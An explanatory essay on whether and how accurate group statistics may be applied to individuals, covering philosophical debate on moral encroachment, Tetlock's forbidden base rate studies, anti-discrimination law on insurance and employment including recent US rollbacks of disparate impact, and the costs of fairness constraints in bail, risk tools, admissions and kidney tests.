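The same statistic can be good enough to rely on when a mistake would be harmless. A guest who wants a drink may assume that Franklin is an attendant and walk over to him, if she knows that all attendants wear nameplates and will look for one before she speaks. Bolinger also imagines Franklin dressing as an attendant for a Halloween party at a club where all the staff are white. A woman who hands him her coat check there does not wrong him, because he chose to dress as an attendant.

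The requirement also applies to cases that don't involve race. Suppose a bus injures someone in a town where one company owns 90% of the buses. Bolinger thinks a court shouldn't hold that company liable on this figure alone. But if two companies ran equal numbers of buses, the court could rely on a witness who identifies the right company 80% of the time. A court that relied on market share would blame the larger company for every accident that lacked better evidence, whereas a witness's mistakes would affect both companies.

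### Beliefs about probabilities, and beliefs that wrong

Sarah Moss, another philosopher, goes further, using the example of a consultant who visits an office where almost every woman is an administrative assistant, sees a woman in the corridor and concludes that she is one too. Under Moss's rule of consideration, when we form beliefs about people, we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that they may be exceptions to a generalisation. The consultant hasn't ruled out that this woman is an exception, so he doesn't know that she is an assistant. Moss applies the rule to beliefs about probability too, so he may also be wrong to conclude that she is *probably* an assistant.

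Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief can wrong the person it is about even if nobody acts on it. They call this **doxastic wronging**. Basu's main example is Spencer, a waiter who reads about a well-documented tendency for Black diners to tip less. He predicts that Jamal, a Black diner at someone else's table, will tip below the average, and he turns out to be right. Basu thinks Spencer has wronged Jamal anyway. She and Schroeder conclude that such beliefs have high moral stakes and so need stronger evidence. Basu adds that if racist policies produced the evidence, as at the Cosmos Club, a person has to look for more evidence before forming such a belief about an individual.

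High stakes can also favour relying on a generalisation. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* discusses racial generalisations that seem easier to justify because so much depends on them. A possible example is a doctor who offers a Black patient an extra test because Black patients have a higher rate of some disease and missing it would be worse than testing unnecessarily. Moral encroachment therefore doesn't always protect people from generalisations about their race.

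### The evidentialist reply

Evidentialists think that whether a belief is justified depends only on the evidence. Gardiner defends this view in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, arguing that these examples contain ordinary mistakes that we can criticise without bringing morality into the standard of evidence.

Some of the mistakes are in what people infer from the statistics. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we can conclude that it was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow. Spencer makes the same mistake if he believes outright that Jamal will tip badly. People also exaggerate what a difference between groups implies about individuals. Suppose 3 in 1,000 men in one group and 1 in 1,000 in another commit robbery. The rate is three times as high in the first group, but 99.7% of the men in that group commit no robbery, and anyone who fears a man because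 he belongs to it is misusing the statistic.

Others are mistakes of attention. Gardiner notes that Franklin was 80 and hosting friends, so the woman should have realised from his age and behaviour, as well as his clothes, that he wasn't an attendant. She noticed his race and overlooked better evidence. The consultant may similarly have noticed a woman's sex and missed that she was coming out of a laboratory in a lab coat.

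People may also be at fault for how they behave or what else they believe. The woman at the club was rude, and Spencer seems to resent people who tip badly. Gardiner suggests that Spencer could instead connect the statistic with lower incomes and different customs, which would not reflect badly on Jamal's character. Jessie Munton, another philosopher, describes a related mistake in which people accept a true crime statistic but wrongly take it to show what a group is like by nature.

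Gardiner also thinks moral encroachment has odd consequences. A teacher who believed that half the class would do better than average but, out of kindness, formed no view about the other half would be reasoning badly. Refusing to apply group statistics to individuals could also hide injustice, since part of the injustice of unequal imprisonment is that being Black makes a particular person more likely to go to prison.

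This reply works well for the Cosmos Club, where the woman had plenty of evidence against her guess. It is less complete when someone has no other evidence. Suppose the consultant has seen only a woman's name on a staff list. Gardiner would let him believe she is probably an assistant, as long as he holds the belief tentatively and gives it up readily. Moss may still object. Bolinger's account could also allow the belief, if the consultant will find out the woman's job before he says anything that depends on it. Evidentialists and supporters of moral encroachment can therefore give him much the same practical advice, although they disagree about why it is right.

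### Does any version require denying the statistic?

The positions differ over which step the consultant may take from the figure for the office to the woman in front of him.

| | "Almost all the women here are assistants" | "She is probably an assistant" | "She is an assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardiner | Allowed | Allowed if all his evidence supports it | Usually needs more than statistics |
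| Bolinger | Allowed | Allowed if her sex is the right basis for the estimate | Allowed if a mistake would cost little |
| Moss | Allowed | Often not allowed | Not allowed |
| Basu and Schroeder | Allowed | Basu objects, Schroeder leaves it open | Needs more evidence |

None of them requires him to deny the first claim. Moral encroachment might also raise the standard for claims about groups, so he would need better data before believing something damaging about women in general. But good data could meet that standard. Schroeder holds that moral considerations can be reasons against a belief but never reasons for one. So they might require the consultant to suspend judgement, but not to believe that few of the women are assistants.

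A norm that did require inaccurate beliefs would be more like the one Sarah Stroud describes for friendship. She has argued that being a good friend sometimes involves disbelieving a damaging story about a friend even when the evidence supports it, and she accepts that this is irrational. Basu and Schroeder want to avoid that result for race by showing that a rational person doesn't have to draw the racist conclusion.

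Moss's version comes closest to conflicting with the facts. Suppose 90 of the 100 women at the firm are assistants and the consultant knows nothing else about any of them. If he guessed that each was an assistant, he would be right 90 times. He can remember that any of them might be an exception, but the figure already allows for ten exceptions. If he refuses to believe that a particular woman is probably an assistant, he needs a reason to treat the figure as irrelevant to her. Moss could answer that evidence about people, unlike evidence about birds, has to leave room for their choices.

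### What people do with a "forbidden base rate"

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people react to **forbidden base rates**, their term for statistics that would improve a prediction but that a moral or political community finds deeply offensive to use. They first used a questionnaire on racial attitudes to sort US students into racial liberals, moderates and conservatives.

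In one experiment, 199 students read about an insurance executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Each year, fire or burglary damaged 10% of houses in three of the towns and less than 1% in the others. Some students learned nothing about race, and some learned that the high-risk towns were 85% Black. A group added later learned that those towns were 85% white.

Liberals who thought the high-risk towns were mostly Black most strongly supported charging the same price everywhere, averaging 6.6 on a nine-point scale. The next highest group, moderates with the same information, averaged 4.9. Liberals supported equal prices less when the high-risk towns were mostly white. Conservatives' answers did not differ significantly between the two versions.

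Tetlock and colleagues also asked why the company should ignore the risk figures. Liberals agreed more strongly than the other participants that using the figures would be wrong even if they were true and even if the company lost money (11.4 against 8.2 on two combined questions). But they were no more likely to dispute the figures, or to claim that equal prices would be more profitable in the long run. This suggests that they objected to using the figures but did not doubt them. The comparison seems to have involved only about 40 students, so it could have missed a modest difference. The students also had little reason to doubt figures that the researchers had given them.

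Some students then read that the executive had refused to sell insurance in the high-risk towns. Liberals were angriest when those towns were mostly Black, scoring 44.6 on a sum of seven nine-point ratings. The next angriest group scored 35.7, a difference that was only borderline significant. Because the executive had denied people insurance, the liberals' anger doesn't show how they would have reacted to someone who merely quoted the risk figures.

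In another experiment, 330 students played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio. The yearly chance of a fire was 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 or 1 in 100, depending on the neighbourhood, and the matching premiums were $100, $200 and $1,000. The company could also make a fair profit by charging everyone $430. The students set a price for a homeowner in the riskiest area. Some of them then learned that the population was 10% Black in the safest area, 30% in the middle one and 70% in the riskiest, and could change their price.

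| | Students | Lowered the price | Raised the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial liberals | 52 | 27 (52%) | 1 |
| Racial moderates | 40 | 9 (23%) | 1 |
| Racial conservatives | 48 | 2 (4%) | 9 |

Liberals cut their prices by $190 on average, and the other two groups by $22. Nothing they learned had changed the chance of a fire, so the cuts were a decision about who should pay. Nearly half of the liberals did not lower their price. Participants had read in the instructions that some decision-makers feel a need to update their price after learning about race, which may have encouraged changes.

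Liberals who had unknowingly used the race-linked figures also expressed more interest in attending events such as an African American art show and in joining a rally for racial equality. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing. The effect was just as strong among students who had already had the chance to change their price, so correcting the decision did not seem to be enough for them.

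Gendler describes the students' behaviour as a kind of self-censorship, in which they discounted information that could have improved their reasoning. That description better fits someone who refuses to think about the risk figures than someone who knows them and charges everyone $430. Gendler accepts that a person could take the figures into account and then discount them to share the costs of racial inequality.

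In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, some students did reject the claims themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 225 students to judge one of two sets of claims. One set was about events that could have changed the life of Jesus, such as Joseph leaving Mary, and the other applied similar reasoning to ordinary people. Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to say that the events in the life of Jesus were hard to imagine or would not have had the suggested effects, but they raised no special objection to the claims about ordinary people. In the insurance experiment, racial liberals were angry at the executive for refusing to sell policies, but they did not dispute the risk figures more than other students did. The two experiments asked different questions, and a speculation about history is easier to doubt than a fire rate that the researchers have supplied.

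## What does the law forbid when the statistics are correct?

In Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, many racial liberals chose to charge every homeowner the same price, although they did not dispute the fire statistics. Courts have sometimes ordered employers and insurers to do much the same. The two best-known rulings, one American and one European, concern the fact that women live longer than men on average, and neither depended on an error in the statistics.

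### Women who paid more for the same pension

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension fund for its 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. A man and a woman of the same age, seniority and salary would get the same monthly pension. The Department expected to pay the women for a few more years, so it required them to contribute 14.84% more than comparable men.

The women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour in *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). According to the majority opinion, both sides accepted that women live longer as a class. Justice Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify an individual whom it does not fit.

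Stevens's argument rests on the word "individual" in Title VII. Many of the women would die before the average man, and these women took home less pay during their careers but would get nothing back for it in retirement. Stevens compared them to a tall woman applying for a job that requires height. An employer may not reject her on the grounds that most women are too short. The comparison is imperfect, since an employer can measure height but nobody could tell which of the women would die early. Stevens accepted that, but noted that employers often can't foresee how well someone will work either, and Title VII bars them from using sex to predict it.

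The Department argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would be subsidising the women. Stevens answered that weighing fairness between groups was Congress's job, and that Congress had ruled out sorting employees by sex. He noted that actuaries could surely find differences in life expectancy between races too. He added that such subsidies are common in group insurance, where healthy people help pay for the care of the sick and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. In his view, these subsidies seemed fairer than one from men to women only because people were used to them.

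The Department also claimed that it had charged women more because of their longevity, not their sex. The Court rejected this because the Department had used only sex to calculate the difference. The Department also could not defend itself by proving that women's pensions cost more, because Title VII has no exception for discrimination that reflects a real difference in cost.

Under the ruling, employers could still use the statistic indirectly by setting aside equal sums for men and women and letting each retiree buy a pension on the open market. In the earlier pension example, an employer that gave a man and a woman £100,000 each would comply with *Manhart*, even if an insurer then sold the woman a smaller pension. The Court also refused to order refunds of past contributions. It thought that pension administrators could reasonably have believed their schemes were lawful, and that sudden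 liabilities could devastate the funds.

*Reverse Sex Discrimination* (2018) contends that the Court got *Manhart* wrong. It argues that equal pay requires employers to contribute equally for men and women, and that those contributions should buy pensions of equal expected value. This is a version of the insurers' group view of fairness, whereas the Court chose the individual view. The insurance profession, however, accepted part of the Court's reasoning. The Actuary's *Manhart Case* (1978) quotes a brief's concession that lawmakers may bar some classifications, such as those based on race, for reasons of social policy, even if they would work perfectly well for actuaries.

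### The European ruling on sex and insurance

The EU's 2004 Gender Directive banned insurers from using sex to set an individual's premiums or benefits, but let member states make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law.

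The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the challenge in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) and struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. The judges reasoned more narrowly than Stevens had. They held that the EU had treated men and women as in comparable situations when it made equal premiums its goal. An exception with no end date would let member states defeat that goal permanently, contrary to the sex equality guarantees in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This reasoning leaves open whether accurate data could have justified separate prices if the EU had never adopted the goal.

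Advocate General Juliane Kokott, the Court's adviser in the case, had made a broader argument in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (Kokott, 2010). She wrote that it would be extremely inappropriate for a health insurer to use differences in skin cancer risk as grounds for setting premiums by skin colour. She saw no reason to protect people less against sex discrimination, since they can't influence their sex either. She also pointed out that work, diet, smoking and other habits affect how long people live, and she did not think convenience could justify an insurer's using sex as a "substitute criterion" for them.

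Justice L'Heureux-Dubé had raised a similar objection to the premium that Zurich charged Michael Bates. Both objections depend partly on what causes the difference between the groups. If biology turned out to explain most of the gap in life expectancy, Kokott could no longer describe sex as a stand-in for people's habits, though her comparison with race would still hold.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), insurers can't charge two people different premiums simply because one is male and the other female. They can still record customers' sex and use it to estimate total claims, set aside reserves, price reinsurance and target advertising. They can also consider sex when it changes the risk implied by another fact, such as a family history of breast cancer, which implies a different risk for a woman than for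 a man. An insurer can therefore expect more claims from young men, and hold more money in reserve to pay them, while charging young women the same premium.

The guidelines also cover proxies for sex. A motor insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. It may not set premiums by a driver's height or weight. An insurer could check a doubtful factor by looking at men and women separately. If larger engines go with more claims among men and also among women, engine size helps predict claims even when the driver's sex is known.

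### Why age is different

When the Commission wrote its guidelines in 2011, EU law did not restrict insurers' use of age or disability. Even the wider anti-discrimination directive it had proposed in 2008 would have let insurers keep using both. The Commission reasoned that two people of different ages are not in comparable situations when they buy life insurance, so an insurer that charges them different prices based on their risk is not discriminating.

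The EU treats men and women as comparable but 40-year-olds and 60-year-olds as not comparable, even though life expectancy differs within both pairs. Statistics alone therefore can't support the distinction. One reason for it, given by Kokott, is that people's age changes naturally during their lives while their sex does not. Eidelson's argument about patterned inequality also supports the distinction.

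Whether the law allows men and women to be treated differently also depends on the type of contract. The Commission believed that the Test-Achats ruling did not affect a separate directive on workplace pensions, which lets schemes pay men and women different benefits when actuarial calculations justify it. On that view, from 21 December 2012 European law would allow some use of sex as a factor in employers' schemes but not in new private pension contracts. *Manhart* did roughly the opposite, restricting employers but not the private market.

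### When the rule is neutral

*Manhart* and *Test-Achats* concerned direct discrimination. The leading American case on indirect discrimination is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. In 1965 it stopped, but it required a high-school diploma, passing scores on two general aptitude tests, or both for its better jobs. These rules didn't mention race, but they excluded Black workers, many of whom had attended inferior segregated schools, at a far higher rate than white workers. White employees who had joined before the rules existed, and who didn't meet the requirements, did the same jobs well.

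The Supreme Court held that Duke Power had broken the law, whatever its intentions, because it had not shown that the requirements had anything to do with performing the jobs. Congress wrote this approach into Title VII in 1991. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) sets out how a claim works:

1. The person suing identifies a particular practice that has a disparate impact on a group.
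2. The employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

An accurate predictor helps an employer mainly at the second step. If a test identifies people who will do the job well, the employer has a good defence, even if one group passes much less often. The Department had no such defence in *Manhart*, despite its accurate statistics, because it had treated women differently on purpose.

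An accurate rule can still fail at the third step. Suppose the same test applied to the earlier lender that looked only at postcodes. Its scores were calibrated for both groups, but using income instead would have raised its profit and more than doubled its loans to A. Someone refused a loan could point to income as the less discriminatory alternative, and the postcode rule would probably fail. An income rule would be much easier to defend, even though loans would still go to 48% of A and 72% of B.

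The prediction also has to be relevant to the job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that an AI screen for job applicants should be judged like any other screen, by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. A model could predict very accurately whom a company's managers would hire and still fail this test, for example if the managers had favoured men.

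### Can a decision-maker use different thresholds?

Several philosophers have suggested using separate thresholds for different groups when errors harm one group more. But since 1991, Title VII has forbidden American employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

In *Manhart*, Stevens asked whether the employer would have treated a person differently "but for that person's sex". Suppose a bank refuses applicants from group B whose default risk is above 25%, but refuses applicants from group A only above 35%. An applicant with a 30% risk will get the loan if she belongs to A but will be refused if she belongs to B. By Stevens's test, the refusal is direct discrimination, however good the bank's reasons. Phelps's unprejudiced employer fails the same test, because it asked for higher scores from members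 of B. Under this test, it is therefore direct discrimination to use group membership to make decisions more accurate, as well as to use it to make results more equal.

A change that applies to everyone is easier to defend. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict illness instead of medical costs, the share of selected patients who were Black nearly doubled, even though no patient was treated differently because of race. Employers can look for a test that predicts performance equally well and excludes fewer people from one group.

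An employer is legally safer addressing a test's disparate impact when it designs the test than after it sees the results. New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam and threw out the results because too few Black candidates had scored high enough for promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself racial discrimination, because the city did not have strong evidence that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

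US agencies have recently further restricted treating groups differently. The National Law Review (2026) reports that a rule issued in April 2026 stops for-profit lenders from using race, sex or national origin to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes. Mondaq's *EEOC Eliminates Decades-Old Affirmative Action Guidelines* reports that the EEOC withdrew its 40-year-old affirmative action guidelines, which it now considers contrary to Title VII.

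The Department of Labor has taken a similar position on apprenticeships. According to the National Law Review's *DOL Rescinds Affirmative Action Requirements for Registered Apprenticeship Programs* (2026), the Department decided on 6 November 2026 to stop requiring sponsors to set demographic goals. It reads Title VII as preventing agencies and courts from requiring preferences for demographic balance, although a court may order a narrow and temporary plan to remedy intentional discrimination. European law seems more permissive, since Kokott treated measures that help a disadvantaged group as an exception to the ban on direct discrimination.

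### The US retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 the US government has largely stopped enforcing the rules against disparate impact. Many of the changes concern Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, such as schools and public transport.

| Date | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | President Trump | Executive Order 14281 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible |
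| 10 December 2025 | Justice Department | Its Title VI rules now cover only intentional discrimination |
| 22 April 2026 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | It removed disparate impact as a basis for enforcing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| May to July 2026 | Interior, Transportation, Agriculture, Labor and Education departments | They changed their Title VI rules in the same way as the Justice Department |
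| 9 June 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch | It concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional |
| 29 September 2026 | Small Business Administration | It changed its Title VI rules too, and removed provisions on affirmative action |
| 28 October 2026 | EEOC | It withdrew its guidance on criminal records |

KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a similar rule from the Department of Health and Human Services.

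How much these changes matter depends on who else can sue. The National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026) explains that, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals could not sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact rules. Only the government could enforce them, so when an agency drops its rule, nobody can use it to challenge a neutral policy that burdens one group more than others.

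Title VII is different because Congress wrote the three-step test into the statute. An agency can decline to bring such cases, but it can't repeal the test or stop a rejected applicant from suing. An executive order or an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel can't do so either. Credit law is less settled. Fair housing groups sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over its rule in May 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). A federal appeals court also recently let a disparate-impact suit against a credit union go ahead, according to the National Law Review.

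The National Law Review (2026) finds that six agencies' rules, in nearly identical wording, still let investigators use unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination. A company whose software rejects far more Black applicants than white ones could still have to explain why, but the government would now treat the gap as possible evidence of intent rather than as a possible violation in itself.

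### Have agencies rescinded the Uniform Guidelines?

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several agencies adopted in 1978, advise employers on how to tell whether a test has an adverse impact and how to show that the test is related to the job. Under their "four-fifths" rule of thumb, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's. The lender that uses income would fall below this threshold if it were hiring people at the same rates, because 48% is two-thirds of 72%.

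The Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Labor have removed their versions of the guidelines. The EEOC's version, which matters most to private employers, was still in force when the agency sent a final rule for White House review on 16 October 2026. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the EEOC's agenda projected publication in November and an effective date in January 2027. The rule would remove the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law. A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, would end the requirement to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity.

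The EEOC acted faster on criminal records, rescinding its 2012 guidance. The guidance had warned that a blanket ban on hiring people with records could exclude disproportionate numbers of Black and Hispanic applicants. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) says the guidance recommended that employers instead consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involved, and let applicants explain themselves. This would have led employers to use records more precisely, whereas ban-the-box laws hid the records and seem to have led some employers to rely on race.

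The EEOC made the withdrawal effective immediately, but said that employers need not abandon lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, added that Title VII still prohibits job requirements that are "proxies for intentional discrimination". A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact suit over a blanket ban.

### The argument over disparate impact

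The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to discriminate. An employer that fears a lawsuit may choose people by race to improve its figures, which Title VII forbids. The Education Department similarly claimed that schools had balanced their treatment of racial groups because they feared enforcement.

The Office would keep disparate impact only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports three changes the Office proposed. An employer would need to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups and find an alternative that served the employer equally well.

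Defenders of the traditional approach reply that a needless barrier does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told the Associated Press that schools may be more likely to keep harmful policies if they know the Education Department won't investigate. Burrows worries about AI tools that reject qualified people for reasons nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Intent would be very hard to prove in such a case.

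The two sides disagree more about crude predictors than about accurate ones. An employer with a test that clearly predicts performance has a good defence on either view, unless someone finds a less discriminatory alternative. A rule only loosely related to performance, such as a ban on hiring anyone with a criminal record, would be vulnerable under *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that background checks are related to the job, so it would probably protect the ban.

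The Office's worry about pressure on employers has some basis, because proving that a test works costs money and an employer might find it cheaper to adjust its figures. But the law already forbids the most obvious way to do that, setting a different cut-off for each group. *Griggs* also never required equal results from an employer that could justify its test and had no better alternative.

### Laws written for AI

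The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that screen job applicants, score people's credit or price life and health insurance as high-risk. Once its requirements for these systems apply, developers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. Bias against an ethnic group is difficult to find without knowing who belongs to it, and European privacy law generally restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The Act therefore lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only if other data would not be adequate. It does not permit them to use ethnicity to decide who gets a job or a loan.

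Burrows regards traditional civil-rights law as one of the few tools available in the United States until Congress passes new laws on AI, but some states have passed their own. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also forbids them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for such a group. An applicant in Illinois could therefore challenge the effects of an employer's software under state law, even if federal agencies would not take the case.

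## What does it cost to leave accurate group information unused, and who pays?

Insurers in the EU had to stop charging men and women different prices on 21 December 2012, but young men kept having more expensive accidents than young women, so other customers had to pay for part of them. Rules against using accurate statistics often move costs from one group to another. They can also cause new harm, such as a crime that a court could have prevented or a wrong dose of medicine, and this harm sometimes falls on the people the rules were meant to protect.

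### Men's and women's premiums

Before the change, the average claim by an 18-year-old driver in the UK was £4,400 for men and £2,700 for women, according to the National Law Review. If equal numbers of men and women buy cover and claim equally often, a single price has to cover an average claim of £3,550, which is 31% more than the women's average and 19% less than the men's.

Industry forecasts were similar. In Insurance Times' *Gender neutral pricing ‘unfair’ but not all bad, broker says*, AA Insurance expected premiums to rise by up to 30% for the youngest women drivers. Life Insurance International reports Oxera's estimates for German insurers. Oxera estimated that 40-year-old women would pay about 30% more for term life insurance, and that 65-year-old men would get about 5% less income from an annuity, a pension bought with savings. Women's annuity income should have risen, since they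 had previously received less than men.

These forecasts came from an industry that disliked the rule, and the prices insurers later charged are harder to interpret. AA said other changes in the market were masking the largest effects. The rule also covered only new contracts, according to the factsheet *EU rules on gender-neutral pricing in insurance*. Men in Britain still tend to pay more for car insurance. Proxies for sex can preserve such a gap, as Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler explain in *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?* (2016). When insurers have better proxies, the rule raises young women's premiums less but also achieves less.

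Most of this cost is a transfer from young women to young men. But a UK Treasury report warned that cheaper cover could encourage young men to drive in riskier ways, in which case the rule would also have caused some accidents.

### Bail in Broward County

A court can't spread risk across customers as an insurer does. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated what would be lost if a court followed several fairness rules when deciding whom to jail before trial. They trained their own model on ProPublica's records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They assumed that the court would always detain 30% of defendants, the share rated medium or high risk by the COMPAS risk tool, so a fairness rule could change who went to jail but not how many.

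If the court detains the riskiest 30% of defendants, it detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. Each fairness rule closes one kind of gap by applying different risk thresholds to different races.

| Fairness rule | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
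|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means the court would release the person if it considered only public safety. If detention rates had to be equal, then for every 1,000 defendants the court would jail about 50 white defendants it would otherwise have released and release about 50 higher-risk Black defendants in their place. The 9% rise is in violent crime by released defendants, not in all violent crime in the county.

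Black defendants as a group gain from these rules, while some white defendants and the victims of the extra crimes are worse off. The study doesn't estimate who the victims would be. If people mostly commit violence near home and neighbourhoods are segregated, Black residents would suffer much of the increase.

The estimates also depend on strong assumptions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally harmful, although they accept that jailing a child's only carer does more harm. They count only immediate effects and use arrests to measure violent crime.

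The loss in Broward comes from requiring equal results, not from leaving race out of the prediction. The model never used race, and adding it did not improve accuracy. The court can achieve equal results only by using race to set its thresholds, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues think would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard US courts apply when a government classifies people by race.

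### Risk tools that ignore sex

Leaving out sex can matter much more. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp studied the PCRA, a risk tool for people under US federal supervision that does not use sex as a factor. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises their 2016 finding that the tool predicts arrests well for both sexes but overestimates women's risk of reoffending.

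A risk tool that ignores sex can overestimate women's risk when women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have similar records, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women go on to reoffend. The tool can only give them all the average, 46%. That is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women. The women's error is larger because there are fewer of them, so the average is closer to the men's rate. A court that treats anyone above 40% as high risk would be harsher on these women than their actual risk justifies.

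Tools described as gender-neutral frequently put girls, too, in a higher category than their risk warrants, according to *Comparing meters to yards*, which uses data on 241,596 young people in ten US states.

Adding sex to the tool would raise the men's score from 46% to 50%. If the court's threshold were 48%, the men would count as high risk, and each could complain, as Michael Bates did, that he was being penalized for what other men do. But leaving sex out keeps their score below that threshold only by overstating women's risk.

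### A college that can see race

In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that a college that cares about fairness should make the same predictions as one that doesn't and change only how it uses them, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. In their college admissions data, using variables such as race to make predictions could increase both equity and efficiency.

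In an invented example, a college has 500 places, and 200 members of group A and 800 members of group B apply. In each group, half the applicants have strong school grades and the other half have strong test scores.

| | Strong grades | Strong test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 people, 80% would graduate | 100 people, 60% would graduate |
| Group B | 400 people, 60% would graduate | 400 people, 80% would graduate |
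| Prediction that ignores group | 64% | 76% |

A model that ignores group membership learns mostly from B, so the college admits everyone with strong test scores, of whom 380 graduate. If the model used group membership, the college would admit the same number from A but choose those with strong grades instead, and 400 students would graduate. The college could also admit all 200 members of A and 300 members of B with strong test scores. It would then have 380 graduates, as many as with the first model, and twice as many students from A.

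The race-blind college does badly because it picks the wrong members of A. If the same grades and test scores predicted the same chance of graduating in both groups, knowing an applicant's race would not improve its choices. Under the option that doubles A's places, 100 members of B with an 80% chance of graduating lose their places to members of A with a 60% chance. A public college in the United States that set thresholds by race would face the same legal problem as the court in Broward.

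### Race in kidney tests

Doctors usually estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. Earlier studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other people whose kidneys worked equally well. The standard 2009 equation therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*.

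In 2021 a task force from two US kidney organisations recommended removing race from the calculation of eGFR, an estimate of kidney function. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, before the recommendation, some experts thought removing race would be an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought dividing patients into Black and not Black had little scientific merit.

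In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), Inker, Eneanya and colleagues compared estimates from several equations with direct measurements of kidney filtration in 4,050 people, 14% of them Black. The table gives the median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. The average measured rate was about 76 in the same units.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
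|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted again without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race term, as some hospitals had done, nearly doubled the size of the error for Black participants. The 2021 equation's error for Black participants is about as large as the 2009 equation's but in the opposite direction, and its error for everyone else is larger. Still, at least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured rate, which is accurate enough for many clinical purposes.

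These figures suggest that the 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function. But when Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured filtration, the equation was accurate for Black participants. There is much less doubt that removing race from the equation lowers Black patients' estimates.

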